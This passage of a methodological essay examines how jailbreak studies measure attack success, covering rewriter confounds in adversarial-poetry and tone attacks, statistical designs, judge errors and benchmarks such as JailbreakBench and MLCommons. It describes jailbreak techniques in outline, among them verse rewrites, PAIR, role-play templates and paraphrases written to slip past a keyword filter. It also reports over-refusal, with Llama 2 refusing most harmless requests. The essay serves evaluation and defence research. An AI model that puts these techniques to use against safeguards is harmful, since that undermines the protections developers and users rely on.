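ASR(verse) − ASR(verse turned back into prose).

For example, a rewriter might turn "Explain how to bake a layer cake" into a poem in which an apprentice begs for the secret of a tiered sponge, and then turn the poem back into prose as "An apprentice wants to know how to make a tiered sponge. Describe the method." The words "layer cake" are lost in the first step, and the rewriter has no access to the original prompt in the second. The poem and the returned prose therefore have roughly the same vocabulary and, in this example, the same apprentice. An ordinary neutral rewrite would probably have kept "layer cake".

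In the invented study, suppose rewriter A's poems succeed 45% of the time, and the same poems turned back into prose succeed 30% of the time. The round trip then gives a style effect of 15 points instead of 35. The other 20 points come from changes that rewriter A made when writing the poems and that remained when the poems were turned back into prose.

Each assumption could fail. When a rewriter turns a poem back into prose, it may interpret the metaphors and restore the blunt words, which it wouldn't do when turning prose into a poem. It may also make an obscure request clearer. The returned prose may have lost more of the request than the poem did, because it has been rewritten twice and the poem only once. A researcher could test for this loss by turning the returned prose into a second poem. If the second poem succeeds about as often as the first, the extra rewrites probably did little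 damage to the request.

The assumption that effects add up is doubtful for jailbreaks, since Sorokoletova and colleagues concluded that irregular style and softer words work together. If only that assumption fails, the round trip still gives a useful estimate of the effect of verse on prompts that this rewriter has already altered, though this may differ from the effect of verse on the original wording.

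Panda and Rai's neutralization test provides the closest data, because GPT-4.1 both added the tones and removed them. The table compares the two possible baselines, using averages across their sixteen targets.

| Dataset | Tones minus original (points) | Tones minus neutralized (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 26 | 25 |
| MultiJail | 24 | 21 |
| JailbreakHub | 17 | 43 |

The choice of baseline barely changes the apparent effect on HarmBench and MultiJail, but it more than doubles the effect on JailbreakHub, where the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 11.5 to 53.9 points. GPT-4.1 probably removed more than tone from the JailbreakHub prompts, which breaks the assumption that unwanted changes are the same in both directions. Uncertainty about the number of tries affects all three rows.

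A fairer round trip would use the same meta-prompt in both directions and change only the name of the style. Reber and colleagues also warn that some texts have no natural opposite version. When GPT-4o had to rewrite neutral questions about folding clothes as negative ones, it produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". A fearful version of a request for a formula might be equally strained, and the odd wording could affect the target more than the fear does.

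Round-trip machine translation can reword prompts without a meta-prompt. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a study of how language models write, translates sentences from English to Japanese and back to replace their wording while keeping their content. The same process could turn benchmark prompts into machine-reworded controls. But translation favours common words and removes signs of authorship, and it may not preserve the details of a technical request. The controls would also show the effect of only one kind of rewording, which may differ from the effect of rewriting by a chat model.

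### When nobody assigned the styles

All of these designs let the researcher decide which rewriter uses which style, but in prompts collected from the public, the writers have already chosen their own styles. If most of the poems in a collection happened to be sent to a model that was easy to jailbreak, verse would look effective even if it made little difference.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. The researchers randomly assigned the model, the set-up (such as open conversation or summarizing) and the order of three of the defences. But the players chose their own attacks, and a description of each level hinted at its defence. If players favoured one kind of attack against weak defences, it would have a high success rate however effective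 it was.

The researchers therefore defined an interventional attacker success rate, the share of attacks that would succeed if they could make attackers use a given category:

IASR(a, s) = E[Y | set-up = s, do(category = a)].

Here Y is 1 for a success, and "do" means that someone sets the category instead of observing it. The estimated rate for each category is an average of its success rates in each combination of model and defence, using the same weights for every category.

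An invented example shows how this changes a comparison of styles.

| Target | Success of verse (%) | Success of prose (%) | Share of poems sent to it (%) | Share of prose prompts sent to it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Strong | 20 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The raw success rates are 52% for verse and 18% for prose, a difference of 34 points. If each style had gone to the two targets equally often, the rates would be 40% and 30%, a difference of 10 points, which is also the difference within each target.

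This works only if the researcher has recorded everything that influenced both the choice of attack and its success. Pfister and colleagues' causal model includes the target, the defence and the set-up, but not the players' skill. If skilled players preferred certain attacks, those attacks would still seem more effective than they are. In addition, a classifier assigned the categories, and many prompts fit more than one.

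Researchers can adjust for the rewriter in a jailbreak study only if the same rewriters produced text in both styles being compared. The poetry study has no prose by DeepSeek-R1, and statistical adjustment can't make up for that, so someone would need to generate neutral rewrites with DeepSeek-R1.

### Can style and wording be parted?

A critic could object that style can't be separated from vocabulary, since a poet who needs a rhyme has to choose different words. On this view, matching the vocabulary removes part of the style, so the style would be expected to have less effect. Sorokoletova and colleagues accept that perfectly isolated changes aren't always possible.

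The objection is right about some claims. If the claim is that asking this rewriter for verse makes its prompts more effective, gentler words are part of how verse works, and the ordinary neutral rewrite is the right control. In the invented study, that effect is 35 points for rewriter A. If the claim is that metre and rhyme themselves get past refusals, the comparison has to hold fixed any words that would work equally well in prose, and the effect is nearer 15 points. Both figures are correct, and a study can report both if it states which claim each supports.

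The objection is weaker when a style doesn't require the change in wording. Free verse has no rhymes to force a synonym, and a poet can keep a blunt word in the middle of a line. The crossed design can help distinguish a rewriter's habits from the effects of the style. If one rewriter's poems always avoid blunt words and another's keep them, the avoidance is a habit of the first rewriter. If all the rewriters avoid them, including the human ones, verse probably encourages the avoidance.

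Xiao and colleagues found evidence for an effect of style without dividing up the prompt. They kept the test prompts fixed and changed the target model. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 1,000 harmless instructions in a single style, such as requests for a poem or a list, and each copy became especially likely to comply with harmful requests in that style. The wording of the test prompts can't explain the change, because it was the same before and after training.

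The researchers also reworded the requests for a list, to check whether the model had only learned to respond to a familiar opening phrase. Compliance still rose significantly after training on lists. It rose much less when the training and test prompts shared an opening word but not the request for a list. Target models can therefore respond to the form a prompt asks for, and not only to the exact wording of the request. Repeating the experiment with requests written in verse would test whether the same is true of adversarial poetry.

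## How many rewriters does a general claim about a style need?

A neutral rewrite can show how much verse adds to one rewriter's prompts. A claim about verse in general also covers rewriters that the study didn't use. To support such a claim, researchers need to know how much the effect of verse differs between rewriters, which they can't learn from a study with only one.

### An old problem in psychology

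Psychologists faced this problem long before jailbreak studies existed. Suppose a memory researcher compares 20 common words with 20 rare ones. Recruiting more people gives a more precise result for those 40 words, but it doesn't show whether other words would behave the same way. Herbert H. Clark called the mistake of treating the tested words as if they were the whole language "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in the title of a 1973 paper. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

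The remedy is stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of each category under study. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe research on child witnesses that lacked it. Most of these studies had one child and one adult give the same scripted testimony, so they compared two particular people rather than two age groups. Some found the child less credible, some found no difference, and others found the child more credible. Wells and two colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

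Wells and Windschitl argue that a study using a single example of a category has an effective sample size of one, however many participants it has. They add that the example's peculiarities are a confounder if each category has its own single example, but only limit how far the result generalizes if the same example appears in every condition. In a study with one rewriter, neutral rewrites remove the confounder but don't make the result more general.

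In an e-mail experiment, Wells and Windschitl found that psychology students and faculty tended to miss the problem unless the wording made it obvious. One version of their invented study named the two people who represented men and women, instead of calling them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice". Naming the rewriter makes the problem easier to notice in jailbreak studies too. "Verse raised the attack success rate" sounds like a general finding, but "DeepSeek-R1's verse raised the attack success rate" makes it natural to ask what another model's verse would do.

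### The variance of a style effect

Suppose several rewriters each turn different prompts into verse and into plain prose, and a researcher averages the differences in attack success rate (ASR). The variance of that average is approximately

σ²(rewriter)/R + σ²(prompt)/N.

σ(rewriter) is the standard deviation of the true style effect between rewriters, and R is the number of rewriters. σ(prompt) is the standard deviation of the effect between prompts given to the same rewriter, including random variation in individual replies, and N is the total number of prompts. The square root of the expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's estimate and the true average effect. The formula assumes that the rewriters are drawn independently from a population and that each receives the same number of prompts.

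In an invented example, the effect of verse has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between rewriters and 40 between prompts. With one rewriter and 1,200 prompts, the standard error is

√(12²/1 + 40²/1,200) = √(144 + 1.3) ≈ 12.1 points.

A calculation that ignores variation between rewriters leaves out the 144 and gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The study would then report a 35-point effect with a margin of about 2 points either way, but the margin for verse in general should be about 24 points.

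Adding prompts doesn't fix this, since even a million would shrink the second term almost to nothing but leave a standard error of 12.0 points. Adding targets doesn't help either if they all receive the same rewriter's poems, as the 25 targets in the poetry experiment did. But if six rewriters each rewrite a different set of 200 prompts, the standard error is √(144/6 + 1.3), or about 5.0 points, for the same total number of rewritten prompts. If all six rewrote the same 200 prompts, it would be between 5.0 and 5.7 points, depending on how consistent the effect of verse on each prompt is across rewriters.

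Studies with only one rewriter also produce false positives. Suppose verse has no effect on average because it makes some rewriters' prompts more effective and others less effective. With the invented values, about 85% of one-rewriter studies would still report a statistically significant effect, positive or negative. Each result would probably be correct for the rewriter used but wrong as a claim about verse in general.

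Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the general version of this formula for psychology experiments. Each source of variation adds error that shrinks only as its own sample grows. They show that when a study has few stimuli, its chance of detecting a real effect can level off well below 100%, however many participants it adds. If two sources vary by similar amounts and a study has 300 units of one and 10 of the other, adding ten units to the smaller sample usually helps most, and jailbreak studies often have hundreds of prompts and one rewriter.

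### Wider intervals for few rewriters

The example assumes the standard deviation between rewriters is known. In a real study, researchers have to estimate it from the rewriters they used, and an estimate from three or four values is imprecise. They allow for this by using the t-distribution, which gives wider intervals than the normal distribution when the sample is small.

The simplest analysis calculates one style effect for each of the R rewriters and treats these effects as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of these effects divided by √R, and the 95% margin is the standard error times a value from the t-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives typical margins for the invented values, with 1,200 different prompts divided equally.

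| Rewriters | Prompts each | Standard error (points) | Multiplier | 95% margin (points either way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 12.1 | None | The study can't estimate it |
| 2 | 600 | 8.6 | 12.7 | 109 |
| 3 | 400 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 300 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 6 | 200 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 12 | 100 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 8 |

A study with two rewriters can show that results differ between them, but it supports almost no conclusions about rewriters in general. Precision improves most between two and six rewriters. Going from six to twelve narrows the margin of error by only 5 points.

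These margins assume a standard deviation of 12 points between rewriters, which no jailbreak study has measured properly. Panda and Rai's results for eleven tones allow a rough estimate. On HarmBench, the templates raised the average ASR by 9.4 points and GPT-4.1's rewrites raised it by 25.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.5. On JailbreakHub, the same calculation gives only 2.3. Both figures come from two very different rewriters with no neutral versions, so they show only that 12 is not absurd. If the true figure were 3, a study with one rewriter and 1,200 prompts would have a standard error of 3.2 points, which is often good enough, but the study's own data could not show whether the true figure was 3 or 12.

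### A sample or a fixed list?

Statisticians call a factor fixed if the claim covers only the levels in the study, and random if those levels stand for a larger population. Style is usually fixed, because a study that compares verse with prose makes claims about only those two styles. Prompts are usually random, because researchers want to draw conclusions about more than, say, the 200 requests they tested.

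Rewriters can be a fixed list or a sample, depending on the claim. If a company wants to know how its model withstands poems from the three rewriters in its own testing software, those three are a fixed list, and the small standard error that ignores differences between rewriters is correct. A paper on how DeepSeek-R1's conversions affect 25 targets needs only DeepSeek-R1. But a paper that concludes that poetic form defeats safety training makes a claim about rewriters it didn't test, so it must treat the ones it used as a sample.

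The rewriters in a study are never a random sample. Researchers pick models that are cheap, familiar and don't refuse to write attack prompts, so the sample represents, at best, the models that will write them. That population also changes whenever a developer releases a new model. A t-based interval accounts for the small number of rewriters but not for bias in how researchers chose them.

A rewriter also includes a meta-prompt and settings. A study that gives six models the same meta-prompt tests only one set of instructions, and Feffer and colleagues found that the instruction text can also change the ASR. If the meta-prompt tells every model to mask the request, their results will agree partly for that reason.

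### Models from one family

Six rewriters from one developer provide less evidence for a general claim about a style than six independent ones, because models from the same developer are especially likely to share habits such as softening blunt words. A developer may even train a small model on the output of a larger one.

Suppose the style effects of any two models in a family have a correlation of 0.5. In the invented example, six such models with 200 prompts each give a standard error of 9.2 points, compared with 5.0 for six unrelated models and 8.6 for two. The researcher wouldn't notice the loss of precision, because style effects vary less within a family than across the population, and the usual calculation would give a standard error of about 3.7. Close agreement between the six models would look like strong evidence about verse, even though it was partly due to their being related.

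The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and related models can differ considerably. In a comparison of two judges discussed below, the gap between the judges' ASRs varied widely across four models derived from Mistral 7B. Those models were targets, not rewriters, but the result suggests that a family should not be treated as a single model. A study with several models from each of several families can include family as another random factor. For a small study, it is simpler to use one model from each developer.

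### A mixed model for rewriters and prompts

A mixed model can handle rewriters and prompts together. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends this approach for experiments in which people respond to a sample of stimuli. For jailbreak studies, where each reply either succeeds or fails, a suitable version is

logit Pr(success) = β₀ + β₁s + u + vs + p + qs.

The style s is +½ for verse and −½ for plain prose. β₀ sets the overall success rate on the log-odds scale, and β₁ is the average effect of verse. For each rewriter, u is its general skill in both styles and v is how much its style effect differs from the average. For each prompt, p is how easily it succeeds in general and q is how much its response to verse differs from the average. The model estimates the variances of u, v, p and q.

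To fit it, the researcher arranges the data with one row per reply, recording the rewriter, prompt, style and outcome. In R, a common statistical language, the formula is

success ~ style + (style | rewriter) + (style | prompt).

The software estimates the average effect and the variances as the values that make the observed results most likely. If each prompt goes to only one rewriter and is tried only once in each style, q can't be separated from chance, and the last term becomes (1 | prompt).

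The term that matters most for a general claim is v. Suppose β₁ is estimated at 1.5 and the standard deviation of v at 0.8. For a request that succeeds 10% of the time in plain prose, verse from an average rewriter raises the rate to 33%. The rate would be 18% with a rewriter one standard deviation below average and 53% with a rewriter one standard deviation above. Reporting only the 33% would omit this spread, which readers need to judge how well verse from another rewriter might work.

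A common shortcut is to write (1 | rewriter), which keeps u and drops v. This allows some rewriters to be more skilful than others but assumes that verse helps them all equally. Differences in skill largely cancel out when every rewriter writes in both styles, so the shortcut gives an interval for the style effect almost as narrow as that from a model with no rewriter term.

With few rewriters, the model may fail to converge, or may estimate the variance of v as zero even when real differences exist. When a model doesn't converge, Judd and colleagues suggest dropping complicated interactions that are unlikely to matter. The style-by-rewriter term is the wrong one to drop, since a general claim depends on it. It is safer to go back to estimating one style effect per rewriter and computing a t-based interval from those effects.

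### Variances in published studies

Several red-teaming studies report how much results vary between prompts. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested 460 requests in a mixture of Hindi and English with phonetic misspellings, at six temperatures. Without a jailbreak template, success rates had a standard deviation of 37 points between prompts, about 2.7 times the 13.6 points between temperatures for the same prompt. The 37 points describe variation in success rates, not in the effect of a style, so they can't simply replace the invented 40.

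In Aswal and Jaiswal's study, people made the misspellings by hand, but the study didn't compare one writer with another. The attack success rate against Llama-3-8B was 63%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 66%. Aswal and Jaiswal calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the prompts, so it doesn't account for differences between writers. They also trained a model to do the rewriting, and noticed that it sometimes garbled words too heavily. Its prompts succeeded 46% of the time against Llama-3-8B, well below the interval. The automated test used different requests and a single temperature, so the rewriter may not explain the whole 17-point gap.

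Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 attack prompts, half text only and half with images. They fitted a mixed model to ratings of four target models' replies. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between "participants". If a typical prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful rating, a prompt one standard deviation more effective has a 43% chance. A participant one standard deviation above average raises the 10% only to 18%.

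The 0.43 measures how much the 17 people who rated the replies differed in severity. The paper calls both the raters and the prompt writers "participants", but its main text specifies that the model's terms were for annotators and prompts. The model has no term for the 26 writers, so any difference in their skill is part of the 3.67 between prompts, and the 0.43 is not evidence that writers matter little.

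*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar model for eight releases, with variances of 2.32 for prompts and 0.36 for participants, who again appear to be raters. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) is clearer about its random factors, which are 363 prompts and 18 raters. All three models let averages vary between prompts and between raters, but none estimates how an effect varies between writers.

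### Small datasets and other noise

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise often makes it impossible to compare attacks fairly. Common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, without explaining how they chose them. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues therefore want larger datasets and intervals beside every result.

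Their interval covers chance in the selection of prompts, the second term of the variance formula. They also describe problems that don't shrink as a dataset grows. They ran one attack, which optimizes a string of characters, against Llama-3.1-8B in several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. Small differences in the chat template, the character filter and the numerical precision moved the ASR between 71% and 85%. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks. A study of style can cancel much of this noise by using the same implementation in both conditions, but a judge that reacts to style will still distort the measured difference between them.

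Results also vary when an experiment is repeated with the same rewriter. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes six experiments in which a language model conducted the attack, each run three times with identical settings. The standard deviation between runs averaged 7.1 points. The reported rates are consistent with runs of ten or six tasks, where a single changed outcome moves the ASR by 10 or 17 points, so this variation is mostly noise from tiny samples. On a set of ten prompts, Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ASR varied by up to 20 points between random seeds in most configurations, and they advise averaging over at least three seeds.

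Such noise can look like a difference between rewriters. If two models each attack ten prompts once and their results differ by 15 points, two runs of the first model might have differed by as much. In single-pass rewriting, every prompt gets a fresh draft, so this noise averages out as the number of prompts grows, while a consistent difference between rewriters remains.

Beyer and colleagues also note that small datasets are cheaper and let academic groups test ideas quickly, and that as few as 50 prompts can establish a large effect. This is a reason for studies of style to use more rewriters and give each one fewer prompts.

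### A minimum for a small budget

A reasonable minimum is six rewriters from six developers, each randomly assigned a different set of 50 requests. Each rewriter turns every request in its set into one poem and one neutral version, using meta-prompts that differ only in the style they specify. Every prompt gets the same number of tries. With one try each, this produces 600 replies per target, a quarter of the number in the poetry experiment.

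With the invented values, a design with six rewriters and a different set of 50 requests for each has a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95% margin of about 14. That is precise enough to establish a general effect of 35 points but not one of 10. Three rewriters with 100 requests each would use the same number of requests but have a margin of about 31 points. Giving all six rewriters the same 50 requests makes their results easier to compare, but could raise the standard error to 7.5 points.

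A simple sign test needs at least six rewriters to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If verse were equally likely to help or harm a rewriter's prompts, all six effects would point the same way about 3% of the time. With five rewriters, the figure is about 6%. The test ignores the size of the effects, so researchers should publish all six effects beside the average.

Researchers should choose the six rewriters before seeing any results, and report any model that refused and which model replaced it. A team that can use only one or two rewriters can still measure the effect of verse written by those models, as long as it names them in the claim.

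## Which conclusions survive an uncontrolled pipeline, and what should a report disclose?

The studies of verse, tone and tense described so far used one or two rewriters, and none included a neutral rewrite from each rewriter. Some conclusions don't require those controls. The table sorts five common claims by how much they depend on the rewriting pipeline.

| Claim | Dependence on the pipeline | Enough evidence |
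|---|---|---|
| The target can fail | Slight | One saved prompt and a reply that a person has compared with the base prompt |
| A style causes the failures | Heavy | Neutral rewrites from several rewriters, with equal tries, intent checks and judge errors for each style |
| One model is safer than another | Heavy | The same prompts and tries, judge errors for each model, and an order that holds across rewriters |
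| A defence works | Heavy | Attacks built to get past that defence, plus harmless requests to detect needless refusals |
| A model is safe against the best available attack | Total | No finite test; a study can only name the attacks, budget and date |

### When one working attack is enough

One harmful reply is enough to prove that a target model can fail, as long as a person has compared the reply with the base prompt to rule out a false alarm or a rewrite that made the request harmless.

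There is a good case that a security finding doesn't need a controlled pipeline. Attackers choose their own pipeline and don't care whether rhyme or softer wording made the jailbreak succeed. An average over many rewriters is of little use to a developer if one of them reliably produces successful jailbreaks, and waiting to test neutral rewrites could delay a warning about a real weakness. The same reasoning favours reporting the best attack success rate (ASR) that a method achieves, since an attacker would use the best settings.

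In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) accept that an attack's best success rate is meaningful but argue that it can understate the danger. They ran the iterative attack PAIR against Mistral-7B on 100 requests, using its three system prompts and one, two or three rounds of revision. The best of these nine settings, an appeal to authority with three rounds, succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the average was 39.7%. With three rounds, at least one of the three system prompts succeeded on 88%. A developer who fixed only the weakness to appeals to authority could therefore miss the 19 requests on which only the other two prompts succeeded.

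But using three system prompts also allows up to three times as many tries. The researchers didn't run the authority version three times, so it might have succeeded on some of those 19 requests on another run.

They also propose a measure of how unusual the best setting is, (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR, which is 0.425 here. The result depends on which settings the researcher includes. Averaging only the three-round settings raises the mean ASR to 59% and lowers the measure to 0.14.

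The security argument supports the claim that a weakness exists, but not a claim about its cause. A developer who learns that poems get past its model might train the model to refuse harmful requests in verse. If the poems succeeded mainly because of their gentler wording, the same wording will still succeed in prose. The earlier PAIR experiments also show that generalizing about what persuades a model is risky. The authority version was typically the least effective in those experiments, but it was the most effective against both of the targets that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested with a different attacking model.

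### Rankings, defences and claims of safety

Ranking models also takes more than one successful jailbreak, because a buyer comparing two models may already know that both can fail and want to know which fails more often. In the poetry study, the models' ranking changed with the set of poems, so prompts from one rewriter are not enough to rank models.

Claims about defences have a particular weakness, because a poor attack makes any defence look good. In *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark with a library of stored attack prompts, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) resent prompts that had worked on undefended models, this time with defences in place. PAIR's prompts had succeeded on 69% of requests to the model Vicuna, but succeeded on none with a defence called Erase-and-Check. Prompts from another attack still succeeded on 24% against the same defence. The researchers warn that reused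 prompts give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the prompts were not adapted to the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks.

A defence that refuses every request would also have an attack success rate of zero. Chao and colleagues therefore paired their 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even with no added defence.

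The hardest claim to support is that a model is safe against the best available attack, since a low ASR may only mean that the rewriter was weak. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers generally succeed more often, so a result from today's rewriters may not hold for more capable ones.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple and colleagues, October 2026) shows what a large, well-documented pipeline can establish. The team sent 264 base prompts, and rewritten versions of them, to eight open-weight models. They sorted known single-turn jailbreaks by how they work and implemented twelve, with at least one from each of eight categories. They later had to leave one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

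The team chose each attack's settings by trying the documented options on about 15 separate prompts and three models and keeping those with the highest ASRs. When a rewrite was invalid or incomplete, the team replaced it with one from a different attack in the same category. The results therefore describe tuned attacks rather than typical versions of them.

The rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the base prompts to 18.65% for the attack prompts, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, compared with 12 to 15% for encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and small changes to the text.

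The average also combines models with very different gaps. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the mean for the five larger ones must be close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests, and gpt-oss-120b had a gap of only 3.3 points.

Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative and near-zero gaps. A model may be truly robust, or it may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the prompt contains. It may fail to decode a disguised request and give a harmless answer. The judge may fail to decode a disguised reply, and the models' decoding settings may contribute. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, although they have very different implications for safety. Sending harmless requests in the same wrappers would help, because a model that refuses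 those too is reacting to the form.

The judge's errors make the gap harder to interpret. On human-labelled replies, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies as unsafe, about twice the observed 18.65%. The labelled replies came from tests of ten attacks and were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's replies, many of which may have been plain refusals.

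The judge's true error rates on the benchmark's base prompts and attacks are therefore unknown. If it wrongly flags replies to attacks more often than replies to base prompts, some of the 7.57 points come from the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and grade each model relative to a reference model. This cancels errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that vary with the form of a model's replies.

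The results by hazard also have more than one explanation. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards were between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple and colleagues argue that an attack has the most refusals to bypass for the hazards that models refuse most often when asked plainly. A judge that wrongly flags a similar share of odd-looking replies in every category would also bring the rates closer together.

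### What a fixed set of attacks controls

Because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, every model faces an equally persistent attacker and the same intent drift in each prompt. But the prompts may suit some models better than others. An encoded request, for example, tests both whether a model can decode it and whether it will refuse. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, since a model that can't do anything would be safe for that reason alone.

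Prompts may also work unusually well on the models that helped to produce them. The team planned to exclude such models from the targets but missed Qwen2.5-7B, which helped to write the prompts for one attack. The team calculated that removing this attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, which is 6 points if R is 40%. But Qwen was also one of the three models used to choose the settings for every attack, and the formula doesn't cover any bias from that choice.

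The benchmark has no neutral rewrites, so it can't show how much of the 35.7% for role-play and templates comes from the role-play.

### Frozen prompts and fresh ones

An earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text. The models, base prompts, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the fall to 7.57 points doesn't show that models have become safer. Freezing the attack prompts would have removed one of those differences.

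JailbreakBench was an early attempt to allow such exact comparisons. It stores attack prompts with the models' replies, the attack's settings and the number of queries, so later researchers can send the same text to a new model.

Stored prompts become less useful as tests over time, however. One popular template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched it. When a well-known prompt never succeeds, we can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse the request or only to recognize the template. Chao and colleagues also offered the stored prompts as training data for safer models, which is a good use for them but makes them less useful for testing.

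A model can't have trained on prompts generated during the test, but these prompts vary from run to run, and if the attack adapts to its target, each model receives different ones. A change in attack success rate from one year to the next may then come from the rewriter, especially if its developer has updated it.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in which researchers freeze a set of prompts for a while and then regenerate it. They ran existing attacks on four small models, kept the prompts that worked on the largest number of them, and sent those same prompts to every model under test. They then built a second set that shared no prompts with the first. The two sets' rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, which means 4 of the 45 pairs of models swapped order.

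The ranking was fairly stable, but both sets came from the same attack methods and base prompts, so the ranking might change with a new rewriter. The ASR depended heavily on how the researchers selected prompts. Prompts chosen for their success on the small models had an average ASR of 81.8% on the test models, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool. A regenerated set is therefore better suited to ranking models than to measuring whether they have become safer over time.

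MLCommons (2026) describes a more gradual approach, in which it retires individual prompts and commissions new ones to fill gaps in hazard coverage or difficulty. Researchers can also test models on both frozen prompts and fresh ones from the same pipeline. If a new model does much better on the frozen prompts, and older models don't, the new model has probably learned them. This check requires the original rewriter, so it is easier if the rewriter is an open-weight model that the researchers have saved.

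### An example with one paraphraser

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, June 2026) shows how researchers can handle reliance on a single rewriter. The defences Maiorano tested against risks listed by OWASP, a software security organization, included a filter that refused requests containing known jailbreak phrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts, and Maiorano committed all 300 before measuring how the filter handled them, so the results could not influence which ones to keep.

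The filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks and 5% of the paraphrases. Among attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, it blocked two of the eight originals (25%) and none of the paraphrases. Maiorano lists the use of one paraphraser with one set of instructions as a threat to validity, and publishes those instructions, the temperature and the random seed.

This openness lets readers see that Gemini was instructed to avoid the original prompts' trigger words. The filter works by matching such words, so its block rate was almost certain to fall. The study is good evidence that an attacker can evade this filter, but not that ordinary paraphrasing would evade it as often.

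Maiorano also read only 15 of the 300 paraphrases to check for intent drift. Even if all 15 had preserved the original intent, as many as 18% of the full set could plausibly have drifted.

Maiorano also describes two errors in earlier drafts. In one, the test sent requests so quickly that a rate limit blocked at least 98% of them on two targets. With a pause between requests, one of those targets blocked none and the other only 10% of the original prompts. The delay between requests can therefore affect whether a defence appears to work.

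### A reporting checklist

Readers need the following details to judge how far a result depends on the rewriter.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Rewriter | The model, its exact version, the date, and whether it was also a target or judge |
| Instructions | The meta-prompt or a description of it, including any request to disguise words or ask for practical detail |
| Examples | How many there were, where they came from, and whether researchers chose them for their success |
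| Settings | Temperatures, length limits, wrapper text and delays, plus every configuration tested and how researchers chose the final one |
| Tries | The number per request in each condition, the stopping and counting rules, and the one-try ASR |
| Discards | Refusals, unusable rewrites and replacements in each condition |
| Intent checks | The standard, who applied it, how many prompts they checked, and how many failed in each style |
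| Judge | Its version, instructions and temperature, with both error rates for each condition |

If researchers can't publish a meta-prompt, they can describe it using the thirteen dimensions that Feffer and colleagues identified in red-teaming instructions.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that the judge's temperature can substantially change the measured ASR. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR of the Crescendo attack from 86% to 32%. They ask every paper to state this temperature and how many consecutive harmful verdicts it required, both when selecting prompts and in the final test.

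Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend reporting the ASR for every configuration tested, along with the best and average ASR and the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. This takes little extra work, because a researcher who picked the best configuration has already run the others. Publishing the result for each request is even more useful, since readers can't tell from averages which requests succeeded with both of two rewriters.

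### Disclosure and misuse

Most of the checklist is safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a study discarded 12 rewrites or allowed one try per request. The meta-prompt, its examples and the finished prompts are more dangerous because together they can form a working attack. But other researchers need them to repeat the study.

Chao and colleagues argued for openness in 2024. They said that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information the attacks were meant to elicit, and that developers could train models on the prompts. They also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them.

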